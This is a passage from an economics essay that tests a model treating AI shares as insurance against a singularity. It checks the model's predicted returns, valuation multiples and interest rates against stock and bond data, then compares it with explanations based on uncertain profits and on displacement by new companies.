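The model also implies that AI shares should return less than others until a singularity occurs, because the household accepts a lower return in exchange for the insurance. If *p* stays at 1%, AI shares return 5.8% in a year without a singularity and non-AI shares return 9.7%. Since 2015 the Composite has done better than the S&P 500, and Borri and his co-authors found higher weekly returns for companies more exposed to AI. The model can accommodate this only if *p* kept rising throughout, and there is no direct measure of *p* to check whether it did.

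### The level of the multiples

The model's price-dividend ratios run from about 10 to 27, while the S&P 500's ratio was 51 in January 2015 and 94 at its record. Counting buybacks narrows the difference, but the S&P 500 still trades at roughly 35 times total payout.

The model's multiples are low because its parameters imply a very high interest rate. A household this averse to risk, whose consumption normally grows by 2% a year, would want to borrow against its higher future income, so interest rates must be high to stop it. The model's safe rate after inflation is 12.8% with no chance of a singularity and 10.4% at p = 1%. The ten-year US Treasury yield was 4.94% in September 2026, before subtracting inflation.

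Other parameters would give much more realistic price-dividend ratios, but they would also change the predicted premium on AI shares. With γ = 2 and β = 0.99, all shares trade at 33 times dividends when *p* is zero, and AI shares then trade at 1.8 times the multiple of the others at *p* = 0.5% and at 3.7 times at *p* = 1%. The range of 1.3 to 2 therefore depends on one particular set of parameters, and a matching premium in the data would be weak evidence of the probability investors have in mind.

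### A better comparison

S&P's sector figures come closer to what the model describes, although the technology sector is not the same as AI. In the third quarter of 2025, technology shares in the S&P 500 traded at 2.9 times the price-dividend ratio of the other sectors, which is above the predicted range. The multiple was about 1.8, within the range, when measured on total payout instead of dividends. The forward earnings premium of 60% or more in October 2025 was also within the range and corresponds to a *p* of about 0.7%.

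By November 2026, technology shares traded at a 7% discount to the other sectors on forecast earnings. The model can explain this only if *p* fell from 0.7% to zero in thirteen months. It seems unlikely that investors stopped worrying about AI in a year when AI suppliers' sales were doubling. A simpler explanation is that profit forecasts caught up with prices.

### Bond yields around model releases

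The strongest evidence for the model comes from bonds. In Chen's model the household expects to become poorer, so it saves more and interest rates fall. The safe rate drops by 2.4 percentage points as *p* goes from zero to 1%. If investors instead expected AI mainly to make everyone richer, they would save less and rates would rise.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated in the 17 releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole cause.

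The S&P 500 and Nvidia shares showed no clear response to the same releases. In the model, a 0.1-point fall in yields corresponds to a rise in *p* of about 0.04 points, which should lift AI shares by about 4% and other shares by 1.4%. Nvidia's price often moves by 20% over sixty trading days, so thirty releases are too few to detect a 4% effect reliably. The lack of a clear response is therefore only weak evidence against the model.

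The fall in yields has other explanations. Andrews and Farboodi discuss the possibility that AI gains go to rich households, which save most of them and so push up bond prices. Another explanation is that faster growth would make US government debt safer, although the cost of insuring against a US default did not move as this would suggest. Over the longer run, yields have risen, whereas Chen's model predicts a fall, though inflation and many other things also changed.

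### Uncertainty about profits

Uncertainty about growth can raise a company's multiple even if investors don't fear AI. In the earlier Gordon example, a company with certain dividend growth of 5% was worth 33 times next year's dividend at a required return of 8%. If growth is instead equally likely to be 4% or 6%, the company is worth 25 times the dividend at 4% and 50 times at 6%, or 37.5 times on average. Expected growth is still 5%, but the uncertainty raises the price by an eighth.

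Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, used uncertainty about future profitability to explain prices in March 2000, when Nasdaq companies traded at 8.55 times book value. They assumed that investors expected these companies to earn 3 percentage points a year more on book value than other companies, for 20 years on average, and required an extra 3% a year for holding shares in general. The model gives a ratio of 4.87 without uncertainty and 8.55 if the standard deviation of investors' beliefs about the extra profitability is 3.38 percentage points.

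They then tested whether that much uncertainty was plausible. That level would imply that Nasdaq prices should swing by about 47% a year, and the actual figure in 2000 was between 41% and 47%. Chen's paper offers no similar check on *p*. The closest check would be against the safe interest rate, which falls in the model as *p* rises, but many other things move interest rates too.

This explanation fits the past year better than the insurance model does. As companies report profits, investors learn how much the technology earns, so uncertainty shrinks and multiples fall, even when the news is good. But share prices should also have become less volatile, whereas chip shares fell by nearly 30% in five weeks that autumn.

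A later model in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) added a reason for prices to fall while a technology succeeds. At first, the technology's failure would hurt only a few companies. Once the whole economy is about to adopt it, the risk affects everyone, so investors demand a higher return for bearing it.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran that model and found that the fall appears only if the decision to adopt comes on a fixed date. If adoption can happen at any time, prices rise steadily under the original parameters. They also found that the prices and profitability of AI companies rose together from October 2022 to December 2025, with no sign of the fall. Their data end before the autumn of 2026, when AI shares dropped while profit forecasts held up. This matches the pattern they were looking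 for, but rising interest rates and election results could also have caused it.

### Displacement by new companies

Chen took the idea of displacement from *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, 2012). In that paper's model, new companies keep arriving, reducing existing companies' profits and making older workers' skills less valuable. An earlier draft, *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (Garleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2008), explains that investors can't protect themselves because the new companies belong to people who have only just entered the economy. According to Chen's paper, growth shares in this model have high prices and low expected returns because they hold up better when newcomers take business from everyone else.

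In Chen's model, listed AI companies gain from a singularity. In the model by Gârleanu et al., however, innovation threatens listed companies as a group, so investors want a higher return for holding shares in general. The software sell-off of early 2026, which sped up after Anthropic, then still a private company, launched new tools, seems to fit the second model better.

Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015), in *Drifting apart*, point out that new companies account for a significant fraction of the growth in the stock market's total value, and that holders of existing shares don't receive that part. In an extreme example, Anthropic's listing added about $1.5 trillion to the value of the companies on Nasdaq, but the divisor kept the listing from raising the Composite, so people who owned the index gained nothing from it.

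### Data that would tell the explanations apart

All three explanations are consistent with high multiples for AI shares, so a better measure of the valuation gap would not be enough to choose between them. They differ in what should make the gap change.

| Explanation | What should move the premium on AI shares | Useful data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance against a singularity | Fear of losing income to AI | Share holdings of people whose jobs AI threatens, compared with similar people in safer jobs |
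| Uncertain profits | The range of profits investors think possible | Option prices, and the spread of long-term profit forecasts |
| Continuous displacement | The rate at which new companies take value from old ones | Growth in total market value minus growth in the index, adjusted for buybacks and share issues |

Unlike the other models, the insurance model predicts that AI shares would fall relative to others if a government credibly promised to tax AI owners after a singularity and give the money to everyone else, even if the promise left the companies' expected profits unchanged. Suppose the tax is 30% and 15% of the money is wasted. In Chen's formula, the household, which starts with 70% of total consumption, would then consume about 11% more in a singularity instead of 25% less. At p = 1%, the premium on AI shares would drop from 100% to about 14%.
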